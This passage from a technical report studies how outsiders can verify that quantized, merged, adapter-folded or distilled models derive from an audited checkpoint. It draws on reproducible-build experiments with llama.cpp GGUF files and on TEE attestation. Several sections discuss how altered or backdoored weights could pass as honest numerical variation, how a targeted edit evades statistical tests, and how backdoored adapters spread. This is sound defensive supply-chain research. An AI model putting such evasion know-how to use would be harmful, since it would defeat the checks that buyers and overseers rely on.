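Liu and Tsai confirmed what the developer of ggufpacker had already found, that fused arithmetic causes the differences. The tool packages the inputs of a quantization so that others can repeat it. For files made with fused arithmetic turned off, ggufpacker publishes attestations that different machines produced identical bytes. For older files, its Q8_0 packages reproduce the published version exactly, but packages for most of the formats that search for scales need a small correction to match, so ggufpacker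 can't provide attestations for them.

In July 2026 the same developer opened pull request 25353, a proposal for llama.cpp's maintainers to make the setting permanent in the quantization code. It was still open in September, and it is unclear whether the maintainers have accepted it since. The opening lines of ggml's *Release v1.0.0*, the release notes for the library that does llama.cpp's arithmetic, don't settle the question. Until the maintainers accept the change, anyone who wants reproducible quantized files has to know about the setting and turn it on.

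### How software distributors handled a similar problem

Software distributors faced this problem long before model publishers did. Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, publishes both source code and the compiled programs that most people install. Users can read the source code, but they can't tell by looking whether a program was compiled from it. The reproducible-builds movement set out to let anyone recompile the source and get the same bytes. After about a decade, more than 96 per cent of the packages in one Debian release pass that test, even when testers deliberately vary the build conditions.

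Much of the work is removing differences that don't matter, such as timestamps, folder names and the order of files. llama.cpp's Debian package had such a difference, and Reinholdtsen (2026), in *Bug#1113813*, pointed to the text of the manual page for its benchmarking tool.

While working on reproducible builds for openSUSE, another Linux distribution, bmwiedemann (2025) reported in *Avoid -march=native when reproducible build is wanted* that compiling llama.cpp on different machines produced different programs, because the build tailored each program to the processor of the machine compiling it. The maintainers accepted a change that stops this when a packager asks for a reproducible build.

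Both fixes make the llama.cpp program reproducible, but that alone doesn't make its quantized models reproducible. A packager can delete a timestamp without changing what a program does, but Liu and Tsai found that honest GGUF files differed in their scales and codes, which can't be removed without changing the model. Two remedies from software still apply. One is to make the output independent of the environment, as the compiler setting did on their two machines. The other is to record the environment so that someone else can recreate it, as Debian does in a small file that accompanies each build.

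### What publishers of quantized models disclose

To find out how many publishers keep such a record, Liu and Tsai took the 200 GGUF repositories with the most downloads on Hugging Face over a month in August 2026. Two contained no GGUF weights, leaving 198 from 61 publishers. They examined one file from each, preferring the four-bit version called Q4_K_M, and downloaded only its first 8 to 16 megabytes, where GGUF stores its metadata.

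They then checked whether an outsider could obtain the full-precision weights and any importance matrix used, and whether the file recorded the quantizer version and any information about the execution environment. No repository passed all four checks. In 148 repositories, only the quantizer version and execution environment were missing.

The figure of 148 is generous because it includes any repository whose stated base model has public weights. For a fine-tuned model, those are the parent's weights, and nobody could recompute the fine-tuned version from them. Counting only repositories that themselves include a full-precision GGUF file lowers the figure to 111.

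The zero result is largely due to the file format. GGUF has no standard field for the llama.cpp release, the compiler or the processor, so no file could have passed based on its metadata alone. Liu and Tsai therefore also searched the publishers' written descriptions. Nineteen descriptions named the llama.cpp release, and eighteen of those came from two publishers' standard templates. Sixty mentioned a platform such as Apple Silicon, but only for running the model. None gave the compiler, processor or fused-arithmetic setting that the publisher had used to quantize the model.

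This zero measures disclosure, not whether the files can be re-derived. An outsider can guess the environment, and a matching hash shows that the guess was good enough, because a wrong file would not produce the right hash by luck. Liu and Tsai re-derived three of the 198 sampled files this way. The share a patient outsider could re-derive is therefore at least 3 in 198, and nobody has measured how much higher it is.

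For 44 of the 198 files, the environment may not matter. Some use eight-bit rounding without a scale search, some aren't quantized, and others use custom formats that Liu and Tsai did not test. They failed the census because the protocol requires a record of the environment for every file, a stricter rule than a buyer checking one file would need.

However, an outsider learns nothing from a failed guess, since the next one might work. A ministry could spend weeks trying compilers on a file that somebody had altered, or give up too early and reject a good file.

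### Rebuilding eight published files

The trial covered four repositories from one Hugging Face account, bartowski, which discloses more than most. They hold one Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights and three Qwen3.5 models with 0.8, 2 and 4 billion. For each model, the account publishes a full-precision GGUF file, the importance matrix, and the Q4_K_M and Q8_0 versions. The description also names the llama.cpp release. Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild the eight quantized files from this information and llama.cpp's standard settings.

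They compared the files tensor by tensor. Comparing whole files would have failed even if every tensor matched, because llama.cpp records in the metadata the name of the folder where the quantizer kept the importance matrix.

The published description alone was enough to match one of the eight files, the Q8_0 version of the 7-billion-weight model. None of the four Q4_K_M files matched. The table shows how many of the 335 tensors in the smallest model's Q4_K_M file matched as more information was added.

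| Information supplied | Arm, default build | Arm, fusing off | x86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description only | 140 | 260 | 260 |
| Description and recipe for each tensor | 193 | 335 | 335 |

The name Q4_K_M refers to a preset that assigns a format to each tensor. For the Qwen3.5 models, bartowski departed from the preset, leaving some tensors at 32 bits and giving others five, six or eight. These changes affected 75 tensors in the smallest model. The description didn't mention them, but every GGUF file's header lists the format of each tensor, so an outsider can copy the list from there.

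The list comes from the file under suspicion, but it only sets how finely to round each tensor. The codes still have to be computed from the source weights. A dishonest quantizer could use the list to choose a damaging mix of formats, but not to get altered weights past the comparison.

The problem affected more than one file. bartowski publishes the smallest model in 23 quantized versions. On x86, Liu and Tsai reproduced none of them from the format name, but reproduced all 23 after copying the tensor list. They then tried a model from IBM's Granite family, which the same account had quantized with a newer release. They matched 263 of the 363 tensors in its Q4_K_M file from the description, and all 363 with the tensor list.

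Other publishers also choose their own mixes of precision. Unsloth says its Dynamic 3.0 files use an improved method for selecting which layers to round more finely. It also publishes its importance matrix, which should help anyone rebuilding the files.

The compiler setting was also missing. With the tensor list supplied and fusing turned off, seven of the eight files matched on x86 and five on Arm. Two of the three failures on Arm were harmless. In each, a single tensor contained all-zero blocks, and the Arm and x86 versions of the software stored them using different codes for zero. The weights were numerically identical, but the different codes changed the file's hash.

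Rebuilds of the Q4_K_M version of the 7-billion-weight model never matched the published file on either machine. Its publisher had used an older llama.cpp release that compiled the quantization code for the build machine's processor, a practice that had also caused trouble for openSUSE. Liu and Tsai tried six combinations of processor, compiler and setting, and the best matched 170 of 339 tensors. Four rebuilds of another old file, from a 1.5-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model, gave three different results, all honestly produced, and none matched the published file.

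Neither case shows signs of tampering. The second file differed from one of the rebuilds by about as much as untampered builds on different machines differ from one another. But that is weaker evidence than a match, and an outsider could not certify the file on that basis.

A buyer also has to connect the quantized file to the checkpoint the developer signed. In most of the trial, W was the publisher's own full-precision GGUF file, not the developer's checkpoint. Liu and Tsai tested the conversion from checkpoint to GGUF once, using Alibaba's checkpoint for the 1.5-billion-weight model and the converter the publisher had named. The result was identical to the published 16-bit file. A newer version of the converter produced the same tensors but different metadata.

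Patodiya separately tested both steps by rebuilding the five faulty Ollama files described earlier, converting the developers' original checkpoints to GGUF and then quantizing them without an importance matrix. Every tensor matched the published files. Patodiya's first comparison had wrongly reported all the rebuilds as different because it hashed the tensors in the order each file stored them. Comparing them regardless of order corrected the error. These files were probably easier to reproduce than most because they needed no importance matrix, but they came from a different registry and publisher than those in Liu and Tsai's trial.

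### Why the importance matrix has to be kept

In the trial, Liu and Tsai used the importance matrices that bartowski had published. They also tried to regenerate the matrix for the smallest Qwen3.5 model from the 16-bit weights, the llama.cpp release and the exact text that the publisher had used for calibration. They checked the text's hash.

Their matrix had the same 186 entries as the published one, with the same token count for each (tokens are the pieces of text that the model reads), but none of the 186 sets of importance values exactly matched the published set. The typical difference was about 0.0055 per cent. The Arm and x86 versions also differed, by about 0.0022 per cent, and turning off fusing on the Arm machine changed nothing.

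Differences this small still changed the quantized model. When Liu and Tsai used their own matrix in a set-up that otherwise reproduced the published file exactly, 141 of the 335 tensors came out different. They presume that the publisher's computer added up the statistics in a way they didn't test. It may have used a graphics processor, which can add numbers in a different order and so change the floating-point rounding.

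For an outsider to recompute the quantized file, the publisher therefore has to keep and publish the importance matrix itself, not just a link to the calibration text, and include the matrix's hash in the signed record. If the publisher has deleted the matrix, an outsider may never be able to verify the file, even with everything else. llama.cpp also has an option that omits all mention of the matrix from the quantized file. If the publisher used it, an outsider would quantize without a matrix and get a mismatch with no visible cause.

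### How much tampering honest differences can hide

A verifier who doesn't know the publisher's environment might still try to tell honest differences from malicious ones by their size. Liu and Tsai tested this by measuring how far each weight moved between two versions of a file, in standard deviations of the weights in its tensor. Between honest four-bit builds, the weights that changed typically moved by 0.014 standard deviations. Altering a code by one step typically moved a weight by 0.27, about twenty times as far.

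They therefore counted the weights that had moved by more than 0.1 standard deviations. The count depends heavily on which two environments the verifier compares. Between two builds on the Arm machine, 0.018 per cent of the weights moved that far, but between an x86 build tailored to its processor and the reference file, up to 0.19 per cent did. A verifier who doesn't know which environment the publisher used has to tolerate the highest figure, or the check will reject files that were honestly produced.

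With the limit at 0.19 per cent, the test caught every model in which Liu and Tsai had altered at least 0.2 per cent of the weights at random positions. Alterations to fewer weights could pass as ordinary variation. In the 1.5-billion-weight model, about two million altered weights could go undetected. A verifier who knows which two environments are involved, but can't recreate the publisher's, could reduce this to about 200,000. The limit is also based on only five pairs of environments, and each further environment that a verifier has to allow for can let more altered weights go undetected.

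These figures apply to alterations scattered at random, which a real attacker would not make. The targeted edit from the previous section escaped every statistical test that Liu and Tsai tried. They conclude that a verifier should check for an exact match rather than measure how different two files look. When honest outputs agree, changing even one code changes the hash.

### Why checking a sample doesn't save much

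Quantizing a whole model again may seem wasteful when a verifier could recompute some of its superblocks (groups of blocks that hold 256 weights in total) and skip the rest. How well this works depends on how many superblocks the attacker has altered. Suppose a file has N superblocks, of which m are altered, and the verifier recomputes k of them, chosen at random. The chance that one randomly chosen superblock is unaltered is 1 − m/N. The chance that all k are unaltered is at most (1 − m/N)ᵏ, which is never more than e^(−km/N). The probability of catching the attacker is therefore at least

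P = 1 − e^(−km/N)

For a probability of 95 per cent, e^(−km/N) has to equal 0.05, which gives k = (N/m) × ln 20, or about 3N/m.

A model with 7 billion weights has about 2.7 × 10⁷ superblocks. If the attacker altered 100 of them, N/m is 270,000 and the verifier needs about 8.1 × 10⁵ checks, or 3 per cent of the file. If the attacker altered 10,000, the verifier needs only about 8,100 checks. But if the attacker altered only one, the verifier has to recompute 95 per cent of the file for a 95 per cent chance of finding it. The attacker chooses how many superblocks to alter, and the targeted edit shows that altering a small group of weights can be enough to change an answer.

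Sampling also saves less work than you might expect from the 3 per cent figure, because the verifier needs proof that each sampled superblock belongs to the published file. A Merkle tree, which combines the superblocks' hashes in pairs until a single hash remains, can prove this using about 25 hashes per superblock. Separate proofs for 8.1 × 10⁵ superblocks total about 0.65 gigabytes.

The verifier must also check the source weights for each sampled superblock. If the developer signed one hash for the whole checkpoint, the verifier has to download all 14 gigabytes to check any part of it. The verifier then has all the data needed to quantize the full model, which Liu and Tsai recommend doing. They ran their experiments on one Apple M4 machine and one workstation.

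### Signed inputs and independent rebuilders

In the protocol Liu and Tsai propose, the quantizer first signs the manifest of inputs described in the previous section. Independent rebuilders then recompute the quantized file from the manifest and sign a statement of whether it matched. They publish these statements in a transparency log, a public record that anyone can add to but nobody can remove an entry from without being noticed. A user who downloads the file can look up the results without quantizing anything.

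If honest quantization always produces the same file, one honest rebuilder is enough to expose a false one. The user doesn't have to trust the quantizer, and a dishonest rebuilder who reports a match can't suppress another's report of a mismatch. If honest outputs differ between environments, rebuilders can compute all of them and accept a file that matches any one. This works only if they know every relevant environment, and nobody knows them all for the two old files that never matched.

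Most of the components already exist. Sigstore runs a transparency log, in-toto provides a format for the manifest, and ggufpacker recomputes the files it packages. Liu and Tsai add a tested list of what the manifest has to include, namely the setting for fused arithmetic, the format of every tensor and the hash of the importance matrix. They also want llama.cpp to turn off fusing by default and to write its release and build settings into each GGUF file. This would make recording the environment nearly automatic for new files but would not help with files already in use.

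Rebuilding a quantized model requires the full-precision weights, so public rebuilding suits open models. A ministry that buys a closed model could ask to run the rebuild itself or name a contractor that the developer accepts. If the developer refuses both, the ministry would have to rely on secure hardware that signs a statement of what the quantizer ran.

The evidence is also narrow. Liu and Tsai studied llama.cpp quantizing Qwen models of up to 14 billion weights and one Granite model on ordinary processors. All the published files in their trial came from one account. They showed agreement between honest outputs on only two combinations of processor and compiler, and a third might need another setting that nobody has identified.

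GGUF is spreading, and Hugging Face has added efficient support for it to transformers, its software library for running models (Sun, 2026, *Transformers now runs llama.cpp quants*). But many quantized models use other methods, such as GPTQ and AWQ, which also rely on calibration data and which Liu and Tsai did not test. Quantizers usually run these methods on graphics processors, where honest runs may produce different outputs even if every setting is recorded. Re-derivation also doesn't help when a server rounds the weights as it loads them, because there is no published file to compare.

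A matching rebuild does not show that the checkpoint is safe. If an attacker has poisoned the checkpoint, an honest rebuilder will reproduce the harmful file exactly and report a match.

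## How can adapters, merges and distilled models be tied to their sources?

Given a good record of the inputs, an outsider can repeat the steps of adding an adapter to a model's weights or merging two models, just as with quantization. Both are arithmetic on existing files, and mostly simpler than searching for quantization scales. Distillation is a new training run, which an outsider can seldom repeat exactly, so outsiders have to rely largely on the trainer's account of which teacher a distilled model came from.

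### What a record for an adapter has to contain

The record needs the hash of the base model and the hash of the adapter. These identify the two files, but the combined model also depends on a scaling factor *s*:

W' = W + *s*BA

The most common software calculates *s* by dividing a setting called alpha by the adapter's rank, which is the number of columns in B. An adapter with a rank of 16 and an alpha of 32 has an *s* of 2. If a host ran it with an alpha of 16, it would apply half the intended change. Alpha is usually stored in a configuration file beside the adapter's weights, so a hash of the weights alone doesn't cover it.

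The record must also state whether the transforming party folded the adapter into the base or kept it separate. Folding means calculating W' and saving it as a new file. An outsider who has the base and the adapter can repeat the calculation and compare hashes.

Folding an adapter into a model can change the model slightly, because each sum is rounded to fit the number format of the saved file. Near 0.34, the common 16-bit format bfloat16 can represent only values about 0.002 apart. If an adapter adds 0.0008 to such a weight, folding rounds the change away, while an adapter kept separate still applies it. Folding in two such adapters together would move the weight up to the next value, but folding them in one at a time, with a save in between, would leave it unchanged.

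Ordinary fine-tuning has the same effect. *Altair-Nidhogg* (Khan, R and P, 2026) studied Laya, a model with 421 million weights that answers multiple-choice questions. After fine-tuning, 16 per cent of the weights in the 16-bit file were still identical to the originals because rounding had erased small updates.

The order of the steps matters much more when one of them is quantization. Suppose the base weight is 0.34, the adapter adds 0.02, and the quantizer rounds to multiples of 0.1:

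| Order of steps | Calculation | Weight in use |
|---|---|---|
| Fold the adapter, then round | 0.34 + 0.02 = 0.36, which rounds to 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Round the base, then add the adapter while the model runs | 0.34 rounds to 0.3, and 0.3 + 0.02 = 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Round the base, fold the adapter, then round again | 0.32 rounds to 0.3 | 0.3 |

Without rounding, the weight would be 0.36. Adding then rounding gives 0.4, and rounding then adding gives 0.32, so both are off by 0.04 and neither is more faithful. But the two orders produce different models, and test results for one don't automatically apply to the other.

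A record that lists only the base, the adapter and "4-bit quantization" can fit more than one model, so the record has to list the steps in order, with the hash of the result after each one. If the quantizer used an importance matrix, the record also has to identify the model that produced the statistics, because the base and the adapted model generally produce different ones.

Even with an otherwise complete record, two folds done honestly may not match bit for bit. With an adapter of rank 16, each entry of BA is a sum of 16 products. Computers can add these products in different orders or use fused multiply-adds, which can change the last digit. The record should therefore include the execution environment, as it does for quantization.

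A match shows that the publisher added this adapter to this base, but not where the adapter came from. Any model with the same layout equals the base plus some difference. If adapters could be any size, a publisher could describe a complete replacement as an adapter, and the check would still pass. A small adapter limits the possible changes, but the one described earlier still holds 131,072 numbers for a single matrix.

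The adapter therefore needs its own training record, naming the training data and the base model. That base may not be the deployed model, since developers often train adapters on a quantized copy to save memory. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that people now commonly share adapters openly, so an attacker can publish a backdoored one for others to download and merge.

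When an adapter is kept separate from its base model, there is no combined file for an outsider to hash. The record can list which base and adapter the host loaded, but not which requests used the adapter. Sharif's draft comes closest to filling this gap, because the host signs each answer together with the hashes of the prompt, the output and the deployed weights. To cover adapters, the host would have to add the adapter's hash and scaling factor to every signed answer, and users would still have to trust the host to report them honestly.

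### Recomputing a merge

Merging tools already work from written recipes. mergekit, an open-source tool for merging language models, takes a configuration file and writes the merged model to a folder. According to its documentation, *Tools for merging pre-trained large language models*, the file contains the merging method, the models or slices of their layers, the base model if the method needs one, parameters such as each model's weight in the mix, and the number format for the calculation.

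That is most of what an outsider needs, but recipes usually identify the parents by name. The owner of a repository can replace the files behind a name, so a checkable record also needs each parent's hash. A description of how the parent was trained can't replace the hash. Khan and colleagues averaged four specialists, versions of Laya that each have one extra skill. Replacing one specialist with another run of the same training recipe, with only the random seed changed, shifted the share of the specialists' gains that survived the merge by up to 8 percentage points.

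The parameters matter as well. In a method called task arithmetic, the merger subtracts the base from each parent, scales the differences by λ and adds them all back to the base:

W' = B + λ(W₁ − B) + λ(W₂ − B)

Here B is the base model's weight. If B is 0.30 and the parents' weights are 0.34 and 0.36, then λ = 0.5 gives a merged weight of 0.35 and λ = 1 gives 0.40. Khan and colleagues found that, with their four specialists, λ = 0.25 raised general accuracy by 1.7 points over the plain fine-tuned model, while λ = 1 lowered it by 9.0 points. A record that named the parents and the method but left out λ would match both merged models.

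Some merge recipes need to record more than the proportions in which the parents were mixed. In *Occamy-1.0* (2026), the developers of a 35-billion-weight model merged two checkpoints that could store equivalent tensors in different layouts, so they first had to match the corresponding tensors. They copied tensors that only one parent had, and kept the tokenizer and configuration of a chosen parent. An outsider who made any of these choices differently would get a different file.

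Efficiency settings can also change the output. *MergePipe* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) speeds up large merges by reading only some of the parents' weights, up to a limit the user sets. In a merge of 20 models, lowering the limit to half changed the merged weights by about 0.09 per cent overall compared with reading everything. MergePipe's manifest records the limit along with the base, the other parents and the method. The manifest is part of MergePipe's own catalogue, so a publisher would still have to sign it for outsiders.

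### Why two honest merges can differ

The result of floating-point addition can depend on the order in which the numbers are added. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 1.004 to 1.00 twice and ends with 1.00. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 0.008, then 1.008, which it rounds to 1.01. Merging three or more models involves such a sum for every weight.

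Most merging software reduces the problem by calculating in more digits than it saves. Khan and colleagues built their merges in 32-bit arithmetic on an ordinary processor, and Occamy's developers also added in 32 bits before converting back to the parents' format. But because there are 65,536 32-bit values for each bfloat16 value, a difference in the last bit still changes the saved weight about once in 65,536 times. Even one different weight changes the hash, and if two machines disagreed in the last bit of every sum, a model with 7 billion weights would end up with about 107,000 different weights.

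An equal average of two models should be an exception, because halving a number is exact in binary arithmetic and a single addition leaves no order to choose. Two machines should produce the same bytes if they use the same formats and round halfway cases the same way. Proportions such as 0.3 and 0.7 have no exact binary form, so the products need rounding, and fused multiply-adds can then change the result.

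Other methods can turn a tiny discrepancy into a large one. TIES keeps only the largest changes in each parent. For each weight, it then picks the sign with the larger total and averages the changes that have that sign. If three parents change a weight by +0.04, −0.01 and +0.02 and TIES keeps all three changes, the positive total is larger and the result is +0.03. But if the changes are +0.02, +0.01 and −0.03, the totals are equal, and a rounding difference in the last digit can switch the result between +0.015 and −0.03.

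DARE randomly drops some of each parent's changes and enlarges the rest to compensate. In an example configuration in the documentation of FusionBench, a library for combining models, DARE drops half of the changes, rescales the others and multiplies the result by 0.3. A change of 0.02 therefore becomes either 0 or 0.012. Two runs with the same configuration but different random seeds would produce different values for roughly half of the changes.

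The record for a DARE merge must therefore include the seed, but the seed may not be enough. CPUs and GPUs can generate different random numbers from the same seed, and mergekit can run on either. The order in which the software processes the tensors also determines which random number applies to which weight. Wang and colleagues fix this order in each merge plan. Alternatively, the publisher could record which changes were kept. At one bit per weight, this takes about 0.9 gigabytes for each parent of a 7-billion-weight model.

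No published test appears to run the same merge on different machines and compare the hashes, as Liu and Tsai did for quantization. The nearest evidence comes from developers checking their own work. Khan and colleagues computed one equal average in two ways and got the same weights, but they used a single set-up and never saved their merged models to disk. Occamy's developers recomputed a sample of tensors after writing the output file and required an exact match. Wang and colleagues ran identical merges five times and reported that the running time and amount of data read were stable, but not whether the output files were identical.

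If a publisher has lost a merge's recipe, an analyst can sometimes estimate it from the weights. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) compared samples of a merged model's weights with samples from its candidate parents and looked for the mixture that fitted best. For one merge that combined DARE and TIES, the estimates came within 0.011 of the published proportions. That may be close enough to expose a false recipe, but it isn't close enough to rebuild the file. If two weights are 0.1 apart, an error of 0.011 in the proportions moves their average by 0.0011, so the hashes won't match.

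### Lineage as a graph

A quantized model descends from one checkpoint, but a merged model has at least two parents, each of which may itself be a merge, so its history is a graph rather than a line. Each set of weights is a point in the graph, with an arrow running to it from every input used to make it. The arrows can't form a loop because each record contains the hashes of inputs that already existed.

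A verifier working through the graph can treat a model's origin as verified if the step that produced it passes its check and the origins of all its inputs are verified. The starting points have no inputs, so they need an attestation that the verifier trusts.

Under this rule, a merged model with one unverified parent is itself unverified. Suppose a merged weight is the equal average of 0.30, from an audited model, and *x*, from an unknown one. The result is 0.15 + *x*/2, which can take any value, depending on *x*. The verifier can confirm the arithmetic if both files are available, but auditing one parent doesn't limit what the merged weights can be. Giving the unknown parent a small share doesn't solve this in principle, although *x* would need more extreme values to have the same effect.

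Many models are published without naming the model they were derived from. Hugging Face lets uploaders name a base model but does not require or check this. Bin Adil and Aamir cite an earlier measurement that more than 60 per cent of the models there document no parentage.

Sharif's single-parent records don't fit such a graph. A more general design needs a list of inputs for every step, and a rule about which steps must be present. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) requires a signed record of every transformation, so that a verifier can detect a stage that someone skipped or ran out of order. It suggests writing such rules for models with in-toto, which already lets the owner of a software process specify who may carry out each step and in what order. Its two case studies are fine-tuning runs with one parent model each, so they didn't test how well the design handles merges.

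### Distillation and further fine-tuning

A student model's weights are not a function of the teacher's weights alone. In the notation of the previous section, the student S is the output of a training run:

S = Train(S₀, P, Y, θ; E)

S₀ is the student's starting weights, P the prompts, Y the teacher's outputs on those prompts, θ the training code and settings, and E the execution environment. The teacher's weights aren't included because they affect the student only through Y. A distillation is therefore recorded as a new training run whose data includes the teacher's outputs.

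To identify the teacher, the record needs the hash of the weights that produced the outputs, including any quantization or adapter. It also needs the teacher's instructions and the settings for choosing each next word, since both affect the outputs. If the developer discarded some answers before training, the record should describe the filter. A developer that obtained the answers through another company's API may know only the model's name, and can't supply a hash.

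Saving Y makes the record much stronger, because an outsider can then inspect the exact data. Saving it is easy if the student learns from the teacher's written answers. But many distillations use the teacher's probability for every possible next token. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens and two bytes per probability, each position takes 300 kilobytes, and a billion positions take 300 terabytes. A developer may therefore save only the highest probabilities, or compute the probabilities during training and save none of them. In the second case, an outsider would need the teacher and the prompts to regenerate the data.

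Two of the records in Sharif's draft could help identify the teacher. The training-data record combines the hashes of all documents in a Merkle tree, so a developer can prove that one document belonged to the data without revealing the rest. The signed answers tie each output to a prompt and to the hash of the model that produced it. A developer could build the training set from signed answers, and an auditor could sample them to check that they came from the claimed teacher. The auditor would still have to trust the host's signature and the developer's claim to have used only those answers.

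If the developer doesn't record the distillation step, comparing weights won't reveal it, because the student's weights don't derive from the teacher's. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool can't detect distillation for this reason. The omission matters because a student may also pick up unwanted behaviour from its teacher.

Further fine-tuning needs almost the same record. It contains the hashes of the starting model, data and code, along with the settings, the random seed, the order of the training examples and the execution environment. The starting model is a direct input this time, and the result often stays close to it, so comparing their weights can support the claim that one came from the other. But the comparison doesn't show which data the developer used or what the model learned from it.

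An outsider can sometimes repeat a training run with little time and hardware, but getting the same weights is harder. Khan and colleagues could retrain Laya in about five minutes on one consumer graphics processor. However, two of their fine-tuned models that differed only in the random seed disagreed on 9.5 per cent of all test decisions, so a record without the seed describes many different models. Even with the same seed, small differences in floating-point arithmetic can build up, since each training step starts from the weights the previous step produced. Unless an outsider can reproduce the environment closely enough to get identical bytes, the link from the data to the weights depends on the trainer's attestation, secure hardware or a cryptographic proof.

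### A complete record for one derived model

Suppose the ministry's supplier starts with the audited checkpoint and has a contractor fine-tune a copy for coding. The supplier merges the two models equally, folds in an adapter for the ministry's report format and quantizes the result to four bits. The table gives the record for each step, where *h*₁ to *h*₈ are the hashes of the outputs.

| Step | Inputs | Settings to record | Output | Link |
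|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train the audited checkpoint | Hashes of data and code | Training settings | *h*₁ | Trusted |
| Fine-tune a copy for coding | *h*₁, hashes of data and code | Training settings, seed, environment | *h*₂ | Trusted |
| Merge | *h*₁, *h*₂ | Equal average, 32-bit sums, saved as bfloat16, tokenizer from *h*₁, tool release | *h*₃ | Can be recomputed |
| Train the adapter | *h*₃, hashes of data and code | Rank, training settings, seed, environment | *h*₄ | Trusted |
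| Fold in the adapter | *h*₃, *h*₄ | Scaling factor, 32-bit sums, saved as bfloat16, environment | *h*₅ | Can be recomputed |
| Convert to a 16-bit GGUF file | *h*₅ | Converter release, number format | *h*₆ | Can be recomputed |
| Compute the importance matrix | *h*₆, hash of calibration text | llama.cpp release, environment | *h*₇ | Trusted |
| Quantize | *h*₆, *h*₇ | Q4_K_M, format of each tensor, llama.cpp release, compiler, processor, fusing off | *h*₈ | Can be recomputed |

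Whoever carries out each step signs its record. To follow one weight through the table, suppose it is 0.30 in the audited checkpoint and 0.38 in the coding model. The merge gives 0.34, the adapter raises it to 0.36, and rounding to the nearest 0.1 gives 0.4.

An outsider needs the files behind *h*₁, *h*₂, *h*₄ and *h*₇, and can compute the others. The supplier doesn't have to publish the merged or folded model, but the hashes of both are still useful because, if the recomputed *h*₈ doesn't match, the outsider can use them to find the first step where the results diverged.

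The evidence that a link "can be recomputed" varies. Liu and Tsai's rebuilds support the conversion and quantization links. The merge should match because it is an equal average, but this is inferred from the arithmetic rather than from a published comparison between machines. The fold is less certain than the merge because every weight involves a sum of many products.

If the fold didn't match, the supplier could publish the folded model. The outsider could then verify every later step exactly, but could check the fold only by measuring how close the two versions are. As with quantization, a tolerance that allows for honest differences could also let deliberate changes through.

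The trusted links also differ in how well an outsider can check them. For the importance matrix, the outsider can recompute the statistics and see whether they are close to the published ones, as they were for Liu and Tsai. For the three training runs, the outsider can check signatures and inspect whatever data the trainers release, but has no comparable check on the weights. If the contractor provides no record for the coding model, all four recomputations can still succeed. The ministry will then know exactly how the supplier combined the audited checkpoint with the coding model, but not where the coding model's weights came from.

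## Can secure hardware or a cryptographic proof replace recomputation?

Recomputation is of little use to a ministry if the developer keeps the weights secret, or if a contractor quantized them on graphics processors whose results vary. Two other methods let the contractor prove that it did the work as claimed, without anyone repeating it. One uses secure hardware, a processor that signs a statement about the program it ran, and the other uses a mathematical proof. Secure hardware looks practical for quantization and merging, although the published trials cover software builds and fine-tuning instead. Proofs still take far more computation.

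### Running a quantizer inside secure hardware

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is part of a computer that the processor isolates from the rest of the machine. In current AMD and Intel products, it is a whole virtual machine with encrypted memory. Administrators can start and stop it, but they can't use software to read its memory or change it unnoticed. As Arko and Asad explain in *Kettle* (2026), the processor also hashes the software that the TEE loads at launch. The processor can then sign a report containing this hash, called the measurement, and a short field that the program fills in. The signing key traces back to the processor's manufacturer, so nobody can forge a report with software alone.

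Suppose a contractor quantizes the ministry's audited checkpoint this way:

1. The contractor publishes a disk image that contains llama.cpp and a small control program. The ministry reviews the source code and notes the image's measurement.
2. The contractor starts the image in a TEE, and the processor measures it.
3. The control program hashes the checkpoint, the recipe and the importance matrix.
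4. It quantizes the checkpoint and hashes the result.
5. It lists all the hashes in a record and puts the record's own hash in the report, which the processor signs.

The ministry checks that the signature traces back to the manufacturer and that the measurement matches the program it reviewed. It then checks that the checkpoint's hash is the one the developer signed, and that the output hash matches the file it received. It doesn't have to quantize anything or see the original weights. If the program starts from the developer's own files, it can also convert them to GGUF inside the TEE, so the link to the signed checkpoint doesn't depend on an unsigned 16-bit conversion. For a merge, the record lists the hash of every parent.

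The process doesn't have to be repeatable, because the TEE's attestation report describes one particular run. This helps with merges that drop changes at random, and with importance matrices, which Liu and Tsai could not regenerate exactly. A TEE could compute the matrix and quantize the model in the same run. But the report can't cover a file already made on an ordinary computer, so the contractor would have to quantize the checkpoint again inside the TEE.

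Liu and Tsai recommend attestation only where recomputation is unavailable, and suggest that GPTQ and AWQ, which usually run on graphics processors, may need it. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that trusted execution environments (TEEs) are widely available on ordinary processors, but that support on graphics processors and other accelerators is inconsistent. llama.cpp's quantizer runs on ordinary processors, so it is easier to protect.

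### What software builders have already tested

Compiled programs raise the same problem as quantized models. In the SolarWinds attack of 2020, intruders on the company's build server added code to updates for its network software without changing the source code. *Attestable Builds* (Hugenroth, Lins and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that compiles software inside a TEE and publishes the signed result in a transparency log.

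The five steps above have a weakness because the measurement covers only what the TEE loaded at launch. Build scripts can run any code, so a malicious script could later change the recorded hash of the source. Hugenroth and colleagues therefore run the build in a sandbox, a restricted area within the TEE. A separate program outside the sandbox accepts the source hash once, before any untrusted code runs, and refuses later changes. A quantizer needs similar protection if it accepts checkpoint formats that can run code when they load.

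They compiled eleven projects, including the Linux kernel and five Debian packages that nobody had yet made reproducible. Together the builds took 82 minutes in a sandbox on an ordinary server, 94 minutes in the TEE and 134 minutes with a stricter sandbox. Starting the TEE added about 42 seconds per build. A quantizer does different work, so its overhead may differ, but these figures suggest that the slowdown is not the main obstacle.

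The ministry also has to know that the measurement matches the source code it reviewed. Arko and Asad solve this by making the disk image reproducible, so anyone can rebuild it and compare measurements. Only the tool still has to be recomputed. One reproducible image could then serve for thousands of models, including those whose weights the ministry never sees.

### Keeping the weights secret

In Kettle, a customer can check the TEE's report before sending any inputs, then send them through an encrypted connection that ends inside the TEE. A developer could use the same method to have secret weights quantized on a contractor's machine without the contractor seeing them.

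*Attestable Audit* (2026) proposes a version for buyers who can't see the product either. The source code, build settings and finished program all stay private, and the public gets only their hashes and the signed report. If this were applied to a closed model, the ministry would learn that the checkpoint its auditors examined produced the quantized file with hash *q*. It would know the hash of the recipe but not the recipe itself. Rounding to very few bits can ruin a model, so the ministry should insist on seeing the recipe even if it can't see the weights.

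### Atlas and linked records

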